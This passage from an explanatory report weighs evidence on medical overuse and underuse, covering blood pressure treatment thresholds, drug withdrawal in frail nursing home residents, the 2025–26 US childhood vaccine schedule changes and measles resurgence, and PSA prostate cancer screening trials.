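The Chinese trial cannot show where the threshold for diagnosis should be. Few patients under usual care had got their blood pressure down to even 140, so most of the benefit may have come from getting it below 140, and less from lowering it further to 130.

In the dispute over the American guideline's threshold of 130, the working group that Woloshin and Schwartz cited saw no net benefit for the 25 million newly labelled people at low risk, but supported drugs for three million at higher risk. The trials pooled by Ettehad and colleagues suggest why. Among people who started between 130 and 139, a 10-point fall cut major cardiovascular events by 13%. That means treating 38 people to prevent one event if their ten-year risk is 20%, and 154 if it is 5%.

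Doctors can recommend the diet and exercise that the guideline advised for the 25 million people without telling them they have a disease. The diagnosis could help if it persuaded people to follow the advice, but it also brings worry and extra appointments, and it may lead to drugs later.

According to WHO, the risk of death rises even at systolic pressures under 130, and supporters of a threshold below 140 can cite this. But a higher risk justifies treatment only if treatment lowers it enough to be worthwhile, and for people at low risk it may not. How far to lower blood pressure in patients already on treatment is a separate question. The meta-analysis *Efficacy and safety of intensive vs. standard blood pressure control* describes growing support over the past decade for a target below 130. That target could be right for patients who need drugs even if millions of people who don't need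 them gain nothing from being labelled hypertensive.

WHO's count of 1.4 billion people with high blood pressure uses the old threshold of 140/90, so someone who thinks the American guideline lowered the threshold too much can still accept this count.

### Stopping drugs in frail old people

The strongest suspicion of overtreatment concerns very old people whose blood pressure is already low. PARTAGE, an observational study, followed nursing home residents aged 80 or over. Those with a systolic pressure below 130 who took more than one blood pressure drug died at twice the rate of the others. The drugs might have caused the extra deaths, or these residents' blood pressure might have been low because they were already dying.

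RETREAT-FRAIL, a French trial led by Benetos (2025), tested the first explanation. It enrolled 1,048 residents of 108 nursing homes who fitted the same description. Their average age was 90, and their average systolic pressure was about 113. Doctors gradually withdrew drugs from half of them and treated the other half as usual. They kept any drug that a patient needed for another reason, such as heart disease. They restarted treatment if systolic pressure reached 160, which was necessary for only seven patients.

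| Outcome | Drugs withdrawn | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Major cardiovascular event | 19.3% | 17.3% |
| Had a fall | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Broke a bone | 7.8% | 9.2% |

Withdrawal had no clear effect on deaths, although the result is compatible with anything from 14% fewer to 21% more. The difference in treatment was also small. Patients in the withdrawal group went from 2.6 drugs to 1.5, but those under usual care went from 2.5 to 2.0, and blood pressure ended up only 4 points apart. The trial is good evidence against the idea that these drugs were doubling the death rate. It does not prove that stopping them is safe, but it suggests that many residents were taking tablets that made little difference to them. The argument for stopping is therefore that residents would have fewer pills to swallow, rather than that they would live longer.

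Earlier trials had been far too small to tell. *Optimising Prescription of Treatment In older patients with Mild hypertension*, the plan for a new English trial, cites a review that found six trials of withdrawal, with a total of 1,073 participants and 18 deaths. RETREAT-FRAIL alone recorded 639 deaths. *Anti-hypertensive drugs deprescribing* describes another English trial, in which doctors withdrew one drug from people aged 80 or over whose systolic pressure was below 150. After 12 weeks, 86% were still below 150, compared with 88% of those who had kept all their drugs. However, a third of the patients had not stayed on the reduced treatment, and 12 weeks is too short to learn much about strokes.

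People over 80 can still benefit from treatment. In HYVET, a placebo-controlled trial in people of that age with high blood pressure, those given drugs had fewer strokes and deaths. *No evidence that frailty modifies the positive impact of antihypertensive treatment*, a later analysis of the trial, found no sign that frailer participants benefited less. HYVET's participants were about as frail as people over 80 in general, so they were probably much fitter than the French nursing home residents. HYVET also tested starting treatment in people whose pressure was high, whereas RETREAT-FRAIL tested stopping it in people whose pressure was low.

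### Who gets too little treatment and who gets too much

Age alone is therefore a poor guide to treatment. An 85-year-old with high blood pressure who lives at home would probably benefit from a drug, while a 90-year-old in a nursing home with a systolic pressure of 113 may be taking two more drugs than needed. Younger people with readings between 130 and 139 and a low overall risk have little to gain from treatment. Undertreatment is most harmful in people with higher readings who are also at high risk for other reasons. Men are more likely than women to go without effective treatment; according to WHO, about 21% of men with hypertension have it under control, compared with 26% of women.

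Rich countries have both overtreatment and missed care. The United States spends more on health care than almost any other country, yet it detects and treats far less hypertension than Canada, according to the officials Fletcher interviewed. In poorer countries, missed care is a much larger problem than overtreatment. Down To Earth's *New WHO report called for prioritising prevention, early detection and effective management* reports that India alone would have to treat another 67 million people effectively to reach 50% control. That is more than twice the number of low-risk Americans whom the lower threshold labelled as ill. Reaching 50% control would prevent an estimated 4.6 million deaths by 2040, a much greater benefit than treating those Americans would bring.

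## Childhood vaccination in the United States, 2025 to 2026

A White House report on children's health brought the language of medical excess into American vaccine policy in May 2025. The report was named after "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA), the slogan of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long campaigned against vaccines. A heading in its chapter on "overmedicalization" stated that American children were on "Too Much Medicine", which was also the name of The BMJ's campaign. The chapter criticised the prescribing of stimulants, antidepressants and antibiotics to children, and also covered the growth of the vaccine schedule, the list of vaccines that federal health officials recommend at each age.

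### The MAHA report and the shorter schedule

The commission behind the report relied heavily on a count of injections. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, the commission counted three by a child's first birthday in 1986 and 29 today, including those given to the mother during pregnancy. Denmark gives roughly half as many. But this count cannot show overuse, because it leaves out what each injection prevents. Several newer ones protect against diseases, such as pneumococcal meningitis, for which babies in 1986 had no vaccine. To show overuse, the commission would have had to name a vaccine whose expected harm to a child at least equals its expected benefit. The commission conceded that no trials had compared the American schedule with those of other countries.

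Other parts of the commission's argument are familiar from the overuse debate. It accused drug companies of distorting research and regulation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *MAHA report blames 'overmedicalization,' pharma's influence for children's poor health*. It also complained that school vaccine requirements and campaigns against vaccine hesitancy discourage doctors from questioning the vaccine schedule. It called for closer scrutiny of the schedule, Fortune (2025) reported, and its report did not have the force of law.

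In December 2025, President Trump told health officials to align the childhood vaccine schedule with those of comparable rich countries, and they issued a new schedule on 5 January 2026. Together with changes they had made since the previous autumn, it cut the vaccines recommended for all children to those against 11 diseases: measles, mumps, rubella, diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, polio, Hib (a cause of meningitis), pneumococcal disease, chickenpox and human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer.

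News reports differ on whether the list previously covered 17 or 18 diseases. *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, gives 17, made up of the 11 plus the six that lost their routine recommendation (rotavirus, COVID-19, influenza, hepatitis A, hepatitis B and meningococcal disease). Contemporary Pediatrics' *Trump signs executive order overhauling childhood vaccine recommendations* (2026) gives 18. The extra one is probably respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of severe chest infections in babies. Some people leave it out because babies get ready-made antibodies against it instead of a vaccine.

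Parents can still get the six vaccines for their children, generally without paying. For most children, the decision moved to "shared clinical decision-making", in which the doctor and the parents decide case by case. Woloshin and Schwartz had made shared decisions central to their plan for reducing overuse. Shared decision-making suits choices that depend on what the patient cares about, such as whether to have a stent for stable angina, but it suits contagious diseases less well because a family's choice also affects other people.

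### The comparison with Denmark

The officials' main reason was that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any of the 20 countries they compared it with. They also argued that most of those countries keep vaccination rates high through trust and education instead of legal requirements. American trust in vaccines was falling, and the officials hoped a shorter, simpler list would restore it.

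The old American schedule was unusually long, as the officials said, but Denmark's, which they used as a model, is unusually short. KFF found that every other country in the comparison recommended vaccines against more diseases than Denmark did, and ten of them, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Australia, covered at least 14. The new American list is the same as Denmark's, with chickenpox added. The officials therefore moved the United States from the top of the range almost to the bottom, while common practice supports only a move towards the middle.

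This comparison, like Dartmouth's comparisons of American regions, cannot show by itself which place is right. The right schedule also depends on the rest of a country's health system. Suppose one country tests every pregnant woman for hepatitis B and another misses one infected mother in ten. The first can safely limit vaccination at birth to babies it knows to be at risk. If the second does the same, some babies will catch the virus, and infection at that age often becomes lifelong.

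Paediatricians objected to the procedure as well as the result. Federal officials had normally changed the schedule only after review by experts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and public debate in its outside advisory committee, but they skipped both steps in January. KFF warned that case-by-case decisions add a step at which a busy clinic can miss a child, and that a narrower recommendation might lower trust instead of raising it. Most American parents did not think too many vaccines were recommended.

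### What the courts have blocked

The January schedule is not in force because a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked it on 16 March 2026, after the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy also set aside votes the advisory committee had taken under Kennedy and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving on it. Kennedy had removed all 17 previous members. The government appealed only the ruling on the appointees, not the block on the schedule.

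The appeals court heard the case on 6 October. The committee had not met since the March ruling, and *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) described the uncertainty that remained in November. In a separate case, a California judge has allowed a group of states to proceed with a challenge to the cuts, according to *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* (Law360).

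Trump has meanwhile tried to reach the same result by executive order. In May he restated the policy in *Realigning United States Core Childhood Vaccine Recommendations With Best Practices* (2026). On 10 August he declared the list of 11 the country's "Gold Standard" recommendations in the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). Vohnoutka (2026) noted in *Executive Order Calls For Fewer Routine Childhood Vaccines, Doctors Push Back* that federal health officials were still recommending vaccines against 17 diseases and that it was unclear whether the order had any legal force. States decide which vaccines schools require, and 24 of them had stopped using the federal list as a source for their own recommendations by January.

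The August order keeps measles vaccine on the list but could make it harder to get. Trump wants separate injections for measles, mumps and rubella to replace the combined MMR vaccine once they are available, with each given at a separate visit where feasible. Two doses against each disease would then take six visits instead of two, with more chances to miss one. Nobody sells the separate vaccines in the United States, and the manufacturer Merck said it could need up to ten years to bring them to market, according to *President’s Executive Order seeks to overhaul childhood vaccines* from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. In the order, Trump promises that the combined vaccine will remain available. The paediatricians' academy warned that delaying or skipping doses was risky while measles was spreading.

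### Why one family's refusal affects others

A person who stops taking a statin raises only their own risk of a heart attack. A child who goes without measles vaccine can infect babies too young to have it, people with weak immune systems, and the few vaccinated people whom it failed to protect. The usual definition of underuse, which considers only the patient's own benefit and harm, therefore understates the cost of a missed vaccine. (Tetanus is an exception, because people do not catch it from each other.)

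The spread of a disease depends on its basic reproduction number, R0, which is how many people one case infects on average when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, only the remaining 1 − *p* can catch it, and one case infects R0 × (1 − *p*) people. An outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, which happens when

*p* > 1 − 1/R0

This is called the herd immunity threshold. *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2026) gives measles an R0 of 12 to 18, so the threshold is between 1 − 1/12, or 92%, and 1 − 1/18, or 94%. Two doses of the vaccine prevent infection in about 97% of people, so coverage has to be slightly higher than the threshold, and health officials aim for 95%.

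The table applies the formula to the share of American children who had both doses when they started kindergarten, at about age five, and treats the rest as unprotected.

| Group | Coverage | Immune | People infected by one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, 2025–26 | 98.9% | 96% | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| United States, 2019–20 | 95.2% | 92% | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| United States, 2025–26 | 92.4% | 90% | 1.2 to 1.9 |
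| Idaho, 2025–26 | 75.2% | 73% | 3.2 to 4.9 |

A fall of less than three percentage points took national coverage from about the threshold to below it. The formula assumes that everyone mixes at random, which is too optimistic because unvaccinated families often live near each other and use the same schools. Measles can spread through such a community even when coverage in the rest of the state is very high.

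Because of herd immunity, the benefit of vaccinating a child also depends on how many other people are vaccinated. Measles kills about one in 1,000 people who catch it. Vaccinating 1,000 children would therefore prevent about one death if every unvaccinated child eventually caught measles, but preventing one death would take about a million vaccinations if only one unvaccinated child in 1,000 caught it. The benefit to each child looks tiny where nearly everyone else is vaccinated, and declining the vaccine there may carry little risk. But if enough parents decline it for that reason, measles comes back and the risk is no longer small.

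### The estimate of 1,129,000 deaths prevented

In 2024, Fangjun Zhou and colleagues at the CDC estimated that routine vaccination would prevent 1,129,000 deaths among the roughly 117 million American children born between 1994 and 2023, or about one death for every 100 children. They modelled each year's newborns from birth to death, first using the disease rates recorded before each vaccine came into use and then using the rates seen with vaccination. They took the difference as the number of cases prevented and estimated how many of those cases would have been fatal. Some of the deaths would have come decades later, because hepatitis B, for instance, can cause fatal liver disease in middle age.

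About two-thirds of the deaths in the estimate are from diphtheria, a throat infection that has almost vanished from the United States. Doctors there have vaccinated against it since before the Second World War, so the model relies on very old records of how common it was. Better housing and medicine might have reduced deaths even without a vaccine, which makes this part of the total uncertain. Excluding diphtheria, the estimate would still be well over 300,000.

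The figure compares vaccination against a whole group of diseases with no vaccination at all, and most of the deaths are from diseases that stayed on the list, so it does not measure the harm the January schedule would have done. Of the six vaccines that lost their routine recommendation, the model included only those against rotavirus, hepatitis A and hepatitis B. The estimate is more useful for indicating how much Americans could lose if distrust spread to the entire schedule.

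### The return of measles

Measles has already come back to the United States, which had officially eliminated it in 2000. Elimination meant that no chain of infection within the country had lasted 12 months. Travellers still brought the virus in, but the resulting outbreaks died out. On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization, the regional office of the World Health Organization, announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their elimination status. Its expert commission concluded that the same lineage of the virus had circulated without interruption for at least 12 months in each of the three countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). The organization had withdrawn Canada's status a year earlier.

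The American measles epidemic began in Texas in early 2025 with two imported cases and had reached 45 states by the following May, according to CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns*. There were 2,288 confirmed cases in 2025, but sources disagree about 2026. Michaud gives 5,412 cases from January 2025 to 13 November 2026, which would leave about 3,100 for 2026. Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026) gives more than 5,400 for 2026 alone. The two figures are so similar that one source has probably applied the total to the wrong period. On either count, measles was spreading at its fastest rate in more than 30 years, largely among the unvaccinated, according to PBS News' *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status* (2026).

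Three people died of measles in 2025. For 2026, Michaud counts eight deaths reported by states, Contagion Live reports ten, and the CDC, which changed its counting method, lists six. There was one death from 2001 to 2011. Untreated high blood pressure kills far more people, but about one in nine measles patients went to hospital in 2025, and measles can weaken a child's defences against other infections.

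Only 4% of the people infected in 2026 had a record of MMR vaccination. The other 96% were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination history. Michaud does not separate those two groups, so some of the 96% may have had the vaccine. Just ten states had kindergarten coverage of 95% or more.

### Did talk of excess cause it?

The MAHA report and the January schedule came too late to be the original cause. The Texas outbreak started four months before the report came out. Officials kept the measles vaccine on the list of 11, and a court blocked that list after ten weeks. Most children who started kindergarten in autumn 2025 had been due for their first dose in 2021, so neither document could have affected more than a late second dose.

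Coverage had also been falling for years. Among kindergarten children, it was 95.2% in 2019–20 and, by the CDC's figures, 92.5% in 2024–25. It fell only another 0.1 percentage points the following year. The average across American counties fell from 93.9% in 2019 to 91.3% in 2024. Kennedy and his commission have no authority in Canada or Mexico, yet each country had more than twice as many cases as the United States in 2025.

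The best-known source of fear about the MMR vaccine is a discredited British study that linked it to autism in 1998, years before The BMJ began its campaign against overuse. In 2025, almost a fifth of American adults thought it was probably or definitely true that the measles vaccine was more dangerous than measles. That false belief is about the vaccine's safety, not about doctors doing too much.

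Government may be more to blame for how long the epidemic lasted. When measles spread through communities in and around New York in 2018 and 2019, local officials required vaccination, fined parents who refused and kept unvaccinated children out of school. Health workers gave 60,000 doses in a few months, and the outbreak ended in under a year. Michaud found little evidence of such measures in Texas, New Mexico or South Carolina, and health departments had lost federal money and staff. The New York outbreak was easier to contain, though, because it was concentrated in a few close-knit communities rather than spread over dozens of states. Kennedy played down the disease, and in January 2026 the CDC's deputy director called the outbreaks "just the cost of doing business". But the CDC's current director has since called the vaccine "absolutely safe", and in October the agency offered states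 another $100 million for their response.

The shorter schedule could still do harm that these figures are too early to show. In the British dispute over statins, high-risk patients stopped taking their tablets after articles about low-risk people appeared. American parents who hear that six vaccines were unnecessary might begin to doubt the other seven. Babies born in 2025 will not appear in the kindergarten figures until about 2030, and the government has made earlier signs of harm harder to detect. Since the start of 2026, states have not had to report several measures of vaccination among children on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, which covers nearly four in ten American children.

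### How much responsibility the overuse critique bears

The critique of overuse gave the MAHA commission a respectable phrase and some ready-made arguments about drug companies and international differences, but it did not supply the commission's conclusion. Critics of overuse judge a treatment by whether it does the patient more good than harm, and measles vaccine clearly does. Parts of the January list are more debatable. A healthy child has little to gain from another COVID-19 vaccine, and asking whether that vaccine should be routine is a reasonable use of the critique. But that requires evidence about each vaccine separately, and the officials mainly compared totals.

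Some people belonged to both camps. In 2025, Marty Makary became head of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves vaccines, and Vinay Prasad took charge of its vaccine division. Makary was the senior author of the survey in which American doctors guessed that 21% of care was unnecessary. Prasad had co-written a book about treatments that doctors adopted widely and later found to be useless. In May 2025, they announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency would generally want new trials before approving COVID-19 boosters for healthy people under 65, and pointed out that European countries mostly limited boosters to older and high-risk people.

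In the same article, Makary and Prasad described the MMR vaccine as safe and highly effective. They worried that falling trust in vaccines had begun to reduce its use, and presented their narrower booster policy partly as a way to restore that trust. On this view, overuse causes underuse, because recommending a vaccine to people who barely need it makes others refuse one they do need. The argument is plausible, and MMR coverage did fall during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. But the pandemic also closed clinics, kept children away from check-ups and made public health a partisan issue, and the effect of the boosters cannot be separated from these other factors using national coverage figures. The two officials also do not speak for the whole movement, most of whose work has nothing to do with vaccines.

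## Cancer screening after warnings about overdiagnosis

In 2012, an expert panel advised American men against routine blood tests for prostate cancer. One of its main reasons was overdiagnosis, the correct detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Unlike the officials who shortened the vaccine list, the panel had weighed the benefits and harms of one specific service. If careful warnings about overdiagnosis lead to deaths, American men are a good group in which to look for the effect.

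The test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the prostate makes. A high level can mean cancer, but an enlarged prostate or vigorous exercise can also raise it, according to CBS News' *Regular prostate cancer screening recommended under new American Cancer Society guidelines*. Doctors began using the test widely around 1990 and found many cancers that had caused no symptoms. *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer* reports that about one in eight American men will be diagnosed with prostate cancer in their lifetime. Far fewer die of it. When the test was new, prostate cancer killed 3% of men, and 5% of Black men, according to The Cancer Letter's *Co-authors explain why ACS strengthened prostate cancer screening guidelines* (2026).

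The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of volunteer experts who grade preventive care for people without symptoms. It advised against PSA testing for men aged 75 or over in 2008, and for all men in May 2012. *Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations* (Mathur, 2017) describes a draft that partly reversed this advice and became final in 2018. The panel now advises men aged 55 to 69 to decide individually with their doctors, and its *Screening for Prostate Cancer* tells doctors not to screen men who express no preference for it. The panel still advises against testing men aged 70 or over.

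### Testing, advanced cancer and deaths

PSA testing fell after 2008, and faster after 2010. In a national survey that Ahmedin Jemal and colleagues analysed, the share of men aged 50 or over who had been tested in the past year was 41% in 2008, 38% in 2010 and 31% in 2013. Testing later recovered somewhat, and Michael Leapman and colleagues found that it rose by about an eighth among privately insured men between 2016 and 2019.

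Doctors did fewer tests, so they found fewer prostate cancers. *Prostate Cancer Statistics* (2026) reports that new diagnoses fell by almost 40% from 2007 to 2014 because doctors found fewer tumours that had not spread. Diagnoses then rose by 3% a year until 2022, and the American Cancer Society's *Prostate Cancer Awareness Month* (2026) reports that diagnoses of advanced cancer rose fastest.

The most worrying change was in metastatic cancer, which has spread to the bones or other distant parts of the body and is rarely curable. *Trends in Incidence of Metastatic Prostate Cancer in the US* covers 2004 to 2018. The table compares the paper's rates with American Cancer Society figures for deaths, both adjusted for the ageing of the population.

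| Measure | Earlier trend | Later trend |
|---|---|---|
| New metastatic cancers, men aged 45 to 74 | Flat from 2004 to 2010 | Up about 5% a year from 2010 to 2018 |
| New metastatic cancers, men aged 75 or over | Down about 1.5% a year from 2004 to 2011 | Up about 6.5% a year from 2011 to 2018 |
| Deaths from prostate cancer | Down about 4% a year from 1994 to 2013 | Down about 0.6% a year from 2013 to 2020 |

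The death rate halved from about 39 per 100,000 men in 1993 to about 19 in 2013, and has hardly moved since.

### Did the 2012 advice cause the rise in advanced cancer?

The Task Force's advice fits the timing of these trends poorly, although supporters of screening often blame it for them. Metastatic cancer began to rise in 2010 among younger men and in 2011 among older ones, before the panel advised all men against the test, so that advice may have prolonged the rise but cannot have started it. The panel's 2008 advice might explain the rise among men over 75, but not the one among younger men. Screening also finds most cancers years before they would spread, so a fall in testing should take several years to produce many more metastatic cases.

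The slower fall in deaths is even harder to blame on the advice. In a large European trial of PSA testing, screening had prevented only seven deaths per 10,000 men after nine years. Most of the slowdown in 2013 therefore had another cause. If less testing did lead to more deaths, most of them would have come in the 2020s or are still to come.

Better scans are another possible explanation. A newer type, PSMA-PET, uses a radioactive tracer that sticks to prostate cancer cells and reveals small metastases that older scans miss. As *Oligometastatic Prostate Cancer* explains, some patients whose cancer would once have looked confined to the prostate now count as metastatic, although their disease is the same. In Dutch hospitals, the share of patients with newly treated metastatic disease who had this scan rose from 8% in 2016 to 62% in 2021, according to *Real-world use of PSMA imaging in metastatic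 castration-sensitive prostate cancer*. Patients who had the scan had less cancer and lived much longer than those who had only the older scans.

But American regulators did not approve the first PSMA scan until December 2020, so the scans cannot explain a rise that was under way by 2011, though they probably do inflate the more recent figures. Doctors do not need a PSMA scan to find tumours that have grown through the wall of the prostate or into nearby tissue, and these also became more common between 2013 and 2018, by 31% among men aged 45 to 74 and 38% among older men.

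Comparisons between places are more informative than national trends, because anything that affected the whole country should have affected all places similarly, however much testing they did. Vidit Sharma and colleagues compared American states from 2002 to 2016. Metastatic cancer tended to rise more where testing had fallen more, but differences in testing accounted for only 27% of the variation.

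Alex Bryant and colleagues made a similar comparison of 128 Veterans Affairs facilities. The share of men tested there fell from 47% in 2005 to 37% in 2019, and the rate of new metastatic cancers rose 52%, from 5.2 to 7.9 per 100,000 men. Facilities with testing rates 10 percentage points higher had 9% fewer metastatic cancers five years later. If testing caused that difference, a 10-point fall would raise metastatic cancers by about 10% (1 ÷ 0.91 = 1.10), roughly a fifth of the actual rise. The full effect may be larger, since five years is a short time in this disease, or smaller, since facilities that test more may care for healthier men.

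Evidence from abroad is weaker than it looks. *Trends in Incidence* cites an Australian study in which newly diagnosed metastatic cancer rose from 17.7% to 31.5% after the American advice. Percentages that high must be shares of all new patients, and that share can rise even if the number of metastatic cases doesn't. Suppose 18 of 100 new patients have metastatic cancer and 82 have early cancer. If less testing cuts the number of early cancers diagnosed to 39, the same 18 patients make up 32% of the total.

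Randomised trials show that screened men develop fewer advanced cancers, so less testing leads to more of them. The Task Force's advice therefore probably contributed to the rise in advanced cancer, but the comparisons between places suggest that most of the rise had other causes, which researchers have not yet identified.

### The European trial after 23 years

The best evidence on what men lose by giving up PSA testing comes from the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer. It began in 1993 and assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69, in eight countries, either to repeated invitations for PSA testing or to no invitation. Most centres tested men every four years, and Sweden every two. *European study of prostate cancer screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a median of 23 years, screening had reduced deaths from prostate cancer by 13% (95% confidence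 interval 5% to 20%), from about 16 to 14 per 1,000 men.

The balance of benefit and harm changed greatly as the trial went on.

| Years of follow-up | Deaths prevented per 10,000 men invited | Extra diagnoses per 10,000 men invited | Men invited per death prevented | Extra diagnoses per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 340 | 1,410 | 48 |
| 16 | 16 | 290 | 628 | 18 |
| 23 | 22 | 260 | 456 | 12 |

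The nine-year row combines figures from NEJM Clinician, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*. After nine years, doctors had found cancer in 8.2% of the men invited for screening and 4.8% of the others, a difference of 340 men in 10,000. Dividing 340 by the 7 deaths prevented gives about 48 extra diagnoses per death prevented.

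Prostate cancer usually takes a decade or more to kill, so at nine years most of the deaths that screening would prevent would not yet have happened. Some of the extra diagnoses were cancers that screening had found early rather than overdiagnosed, since similar cancers were later found in the unscreened group. But the excess shrank by only about a quarter between nine and 23 years, and most of the improvement in the ratio came from the increase in prevented deaths.

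The relative benefit, however, has fallen from about 20% at nine and 16 years of follow-up to 13%. Anssi Auvinen, who runs the Finnish part of the trial, says in Tampere University's *Study confirms sustained reduction in prostate cancer mortality with PSA screening* (2025) that the effect starts to wane when screening stops and largely disappears within nine years. Many of the men who died in the later years had been too old to be invited again.

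False alarms are much more common than deaths prevented or extra diagnoses. According to The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening*, 28% of the men tested had at least one positive result. Most of them then had a needle biopsy of the prostate, and only 24% of the biopsies found cancer.

The average also conceals large differences between centres. After 16 years, the reduction in deaths ranged from 1% to 37%, according to *Comparison of the Swedish and Finnish Centers in the European Randomized Study*. Much of this range seems to come from differences in how many men turned up, how many agreed to a biopsy and how many in the comparison group got tested anyway. In an American trial, PLCO, so many men in the comparison group got tested that researchers widely discount its finding of no benefit, as *The performance of prostate‐specific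 antigen density in long‐term prostate cancer‐mortality risk prediction* notes. Pooling the European trial with PLCO and a British one gives about one death prevented per 1,000 men invited, according to *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults*. That is half the European figure, but the British trial invited men for only one test.

Doctors still disagree about whether two deaths prevented per 1,000 men is a lot. In *The PSA Screening Test and Humility*, published in Sensible Medicine, one doctor describes how he first refused the test, later gave in, and found that the 23-year result strengthened his original objection. The trial's investigators conclude that it supports screening, but they also warn, in remarks quoted by Universimed, that the risks of overdiagnosis and unnecessary procedures "remain considerable".

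By the trial's figures, if a million men aged 55 to 69 permanently gave up screening, about 2,200 more would die of prostate cancer over 23 years, and about 26,000 would avoid a diagnosis. Critics of overdiagnosis warnings are right that those deaths are real and that the nine-year results could not show most of them. The Task Force should have expected this in a slow-growing cancer. But in 2012 most men with low-risk cancer had surgery or radiotherapy soon after diagnosis, so the extra diagnoses did much more harm than they need to now.

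### Active surveillance

A man with low-risk prostate cancer can put off treatment, perhaps for life. Under active surveillance, his doctors repeat the PSA test every few months and do scans and biopsies less often. They offer surgery or radiotherapy only if the cancer grows or proves more aggressive than it first looked. He avoids the risk of incontinence and impotence from treatment he may never need, and if the cancer does progress, there is usually still time to treat it.

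The British ProtecT trial tested how much men risk by delaying treatment. Freddie Hamdy and colleagues assigned 1,643 men with prostate cancer found by PSA testing to surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring. After 15 years, about 3% had died of prostate cancer, with no clear difference between the groups. About four in ten of the monitored men had still not had surgery or radiotherapy. *Task Force to Revisit Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations* (Lin, 2023) lists the mortality result among the findings that have appeared since the 2018 advice.

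Waiting carries some risk. Cancer spread in 9% of the monitored men, compared with 5% of those who had immediate treatment, which could lead to more deaths among the monitored men later. But doctors monitored men in ProtecT less closely than they would today, and the trial included some men with more dangerous tumours who would now get treatment at once.

Surgery had lasting side effects. After twelve years, 24% of the men in the surgery group wore pads for leaking urine, compared with 11% of the monitoring group. If all 12 men with extra diagnoses for each death prevented had immediate surgery, one or two more of them would wear pads than if they were monitored. That is a serious harm, but many people would accept it to prevent a death, and surveillance avoids much of it.

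Matthew Cooperberg and colleagues found that the share of American men with low-risk cancer who chose surveillance rose from 27% in 2014 to 60% in 2021. Jha, the radiologist who defended Rosenbaum, argued that fewer needless tests must mean more missed catastrophes. Surveillance avoids that trade-off because doctors can keep the test and drop much of the harmful treatment that used to follow it.

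Surveillance does not prevent overdiagnosis. A man under surveillance still knows that he has cancer and faces years of appointments and needles. Doctors can reduce the number of diagnoses by doing an MRI scan after a high PSA result and taking a biopsy only if the scan shows something suspicious. Many harmless tumours then go undetected.

### The advice in 2026

The American Cancer Society (2026) cited both the stronger evidence of benefit and these ways of limiting harm when it changed its guideline on 12 November. For the first time since at least 2010, it directly recommends regular screening, with a PSA test every two years for men aged 50 to 69 at average risk. It recommends yearly tests from age 45 for Black men and men with a strong family history. It advises men aged 70 to 74, for whom the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain, to decide individually whether to continue.

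Otis Brawley, the society's former chief medical officer, and Ian Schonman objected the next day in The Cancer Letter's *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026). For nearly 30 years the society had advised men to discuss the test with a doctor first, and Brawley and Schonman fear that "many will hear the endorsement and ignore the limitations". Their fear is the reverse of the critics' worry about overdiagnosis warnings, and just as plausible. The guideline does tell doctors to explain the harms before a man's first test. But its benefits depend on what happens after a high result, and a man whose doctor skips the MRI scan and sends him straight to surgery is getting screening as it was done in the 1990s.

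Other bodies give different advice. The AUA's *Early Detection of Prostate Cancer* (2026), the American urologists' guideline, still starts with a shared decision. According to a summary by Clarke (2026), it advises men who want screening to have a first test at 45 to 50 and then one every two to four years from 50 to 69. In Britain, the national screening committee decided in March against screening all men and published its advice in May, according to IPCSG's *UK Narrows Prostate Cancer Screening to "A Few Thousand" Men* (2026). It recommended tests only for men aged 45 to 61 with a harmful BRCA2 variant and a family history of related cancers. The British and American experts could consider the same European trial, so they disagree largely about how much overdiagnosis is acceptable to prevent one death, and how well hospitals will protect overdiagnosed men from needless treatment.

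The Task Force's 2018 advice remains in force. USPSTF's *Prostate Cancer* (2023) lists an update in progress, with a finished research plan but no draft recommendation. According to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), the panel met in November 2026 for the first time since March 2025, after cancelled meetings and dismissals, and none of the three recommendations it took up concerned prostate screening. The delay matters to patients because most insurers must cover services graded A or B without charge, and PSA testing is graded C.

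### Telling women about overdiagnosis

An Australian trial of breast screening measured the effect of information on its own, which trends in PSA testing cannot show because a panel had also told doctors not to offer the test. Jolyn Hersch and colleagues, who published the trial in *The Lancet* in 2015, recruited 879 women aged 48 to 50, around the age when Australia starts inviting women for mammograms. Each woman received a booklet about the benefits and drawbacks of screening, and a randomly chosen half got a version that also explained overdiagnosis. A few weeks later, interviewers tested what the women knew and asked whether they intended to be screened.

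| Outcome | Booklet with overdiagnosis | Booklet without it |
|---|---|---|
| Had adequate knowledge | 29% | 17% |
| Made an informed choice | 24% | 15% |
| Had a positive attitude to screening | 69% | 83% |
| Intended to have screening | 74% | 87% |

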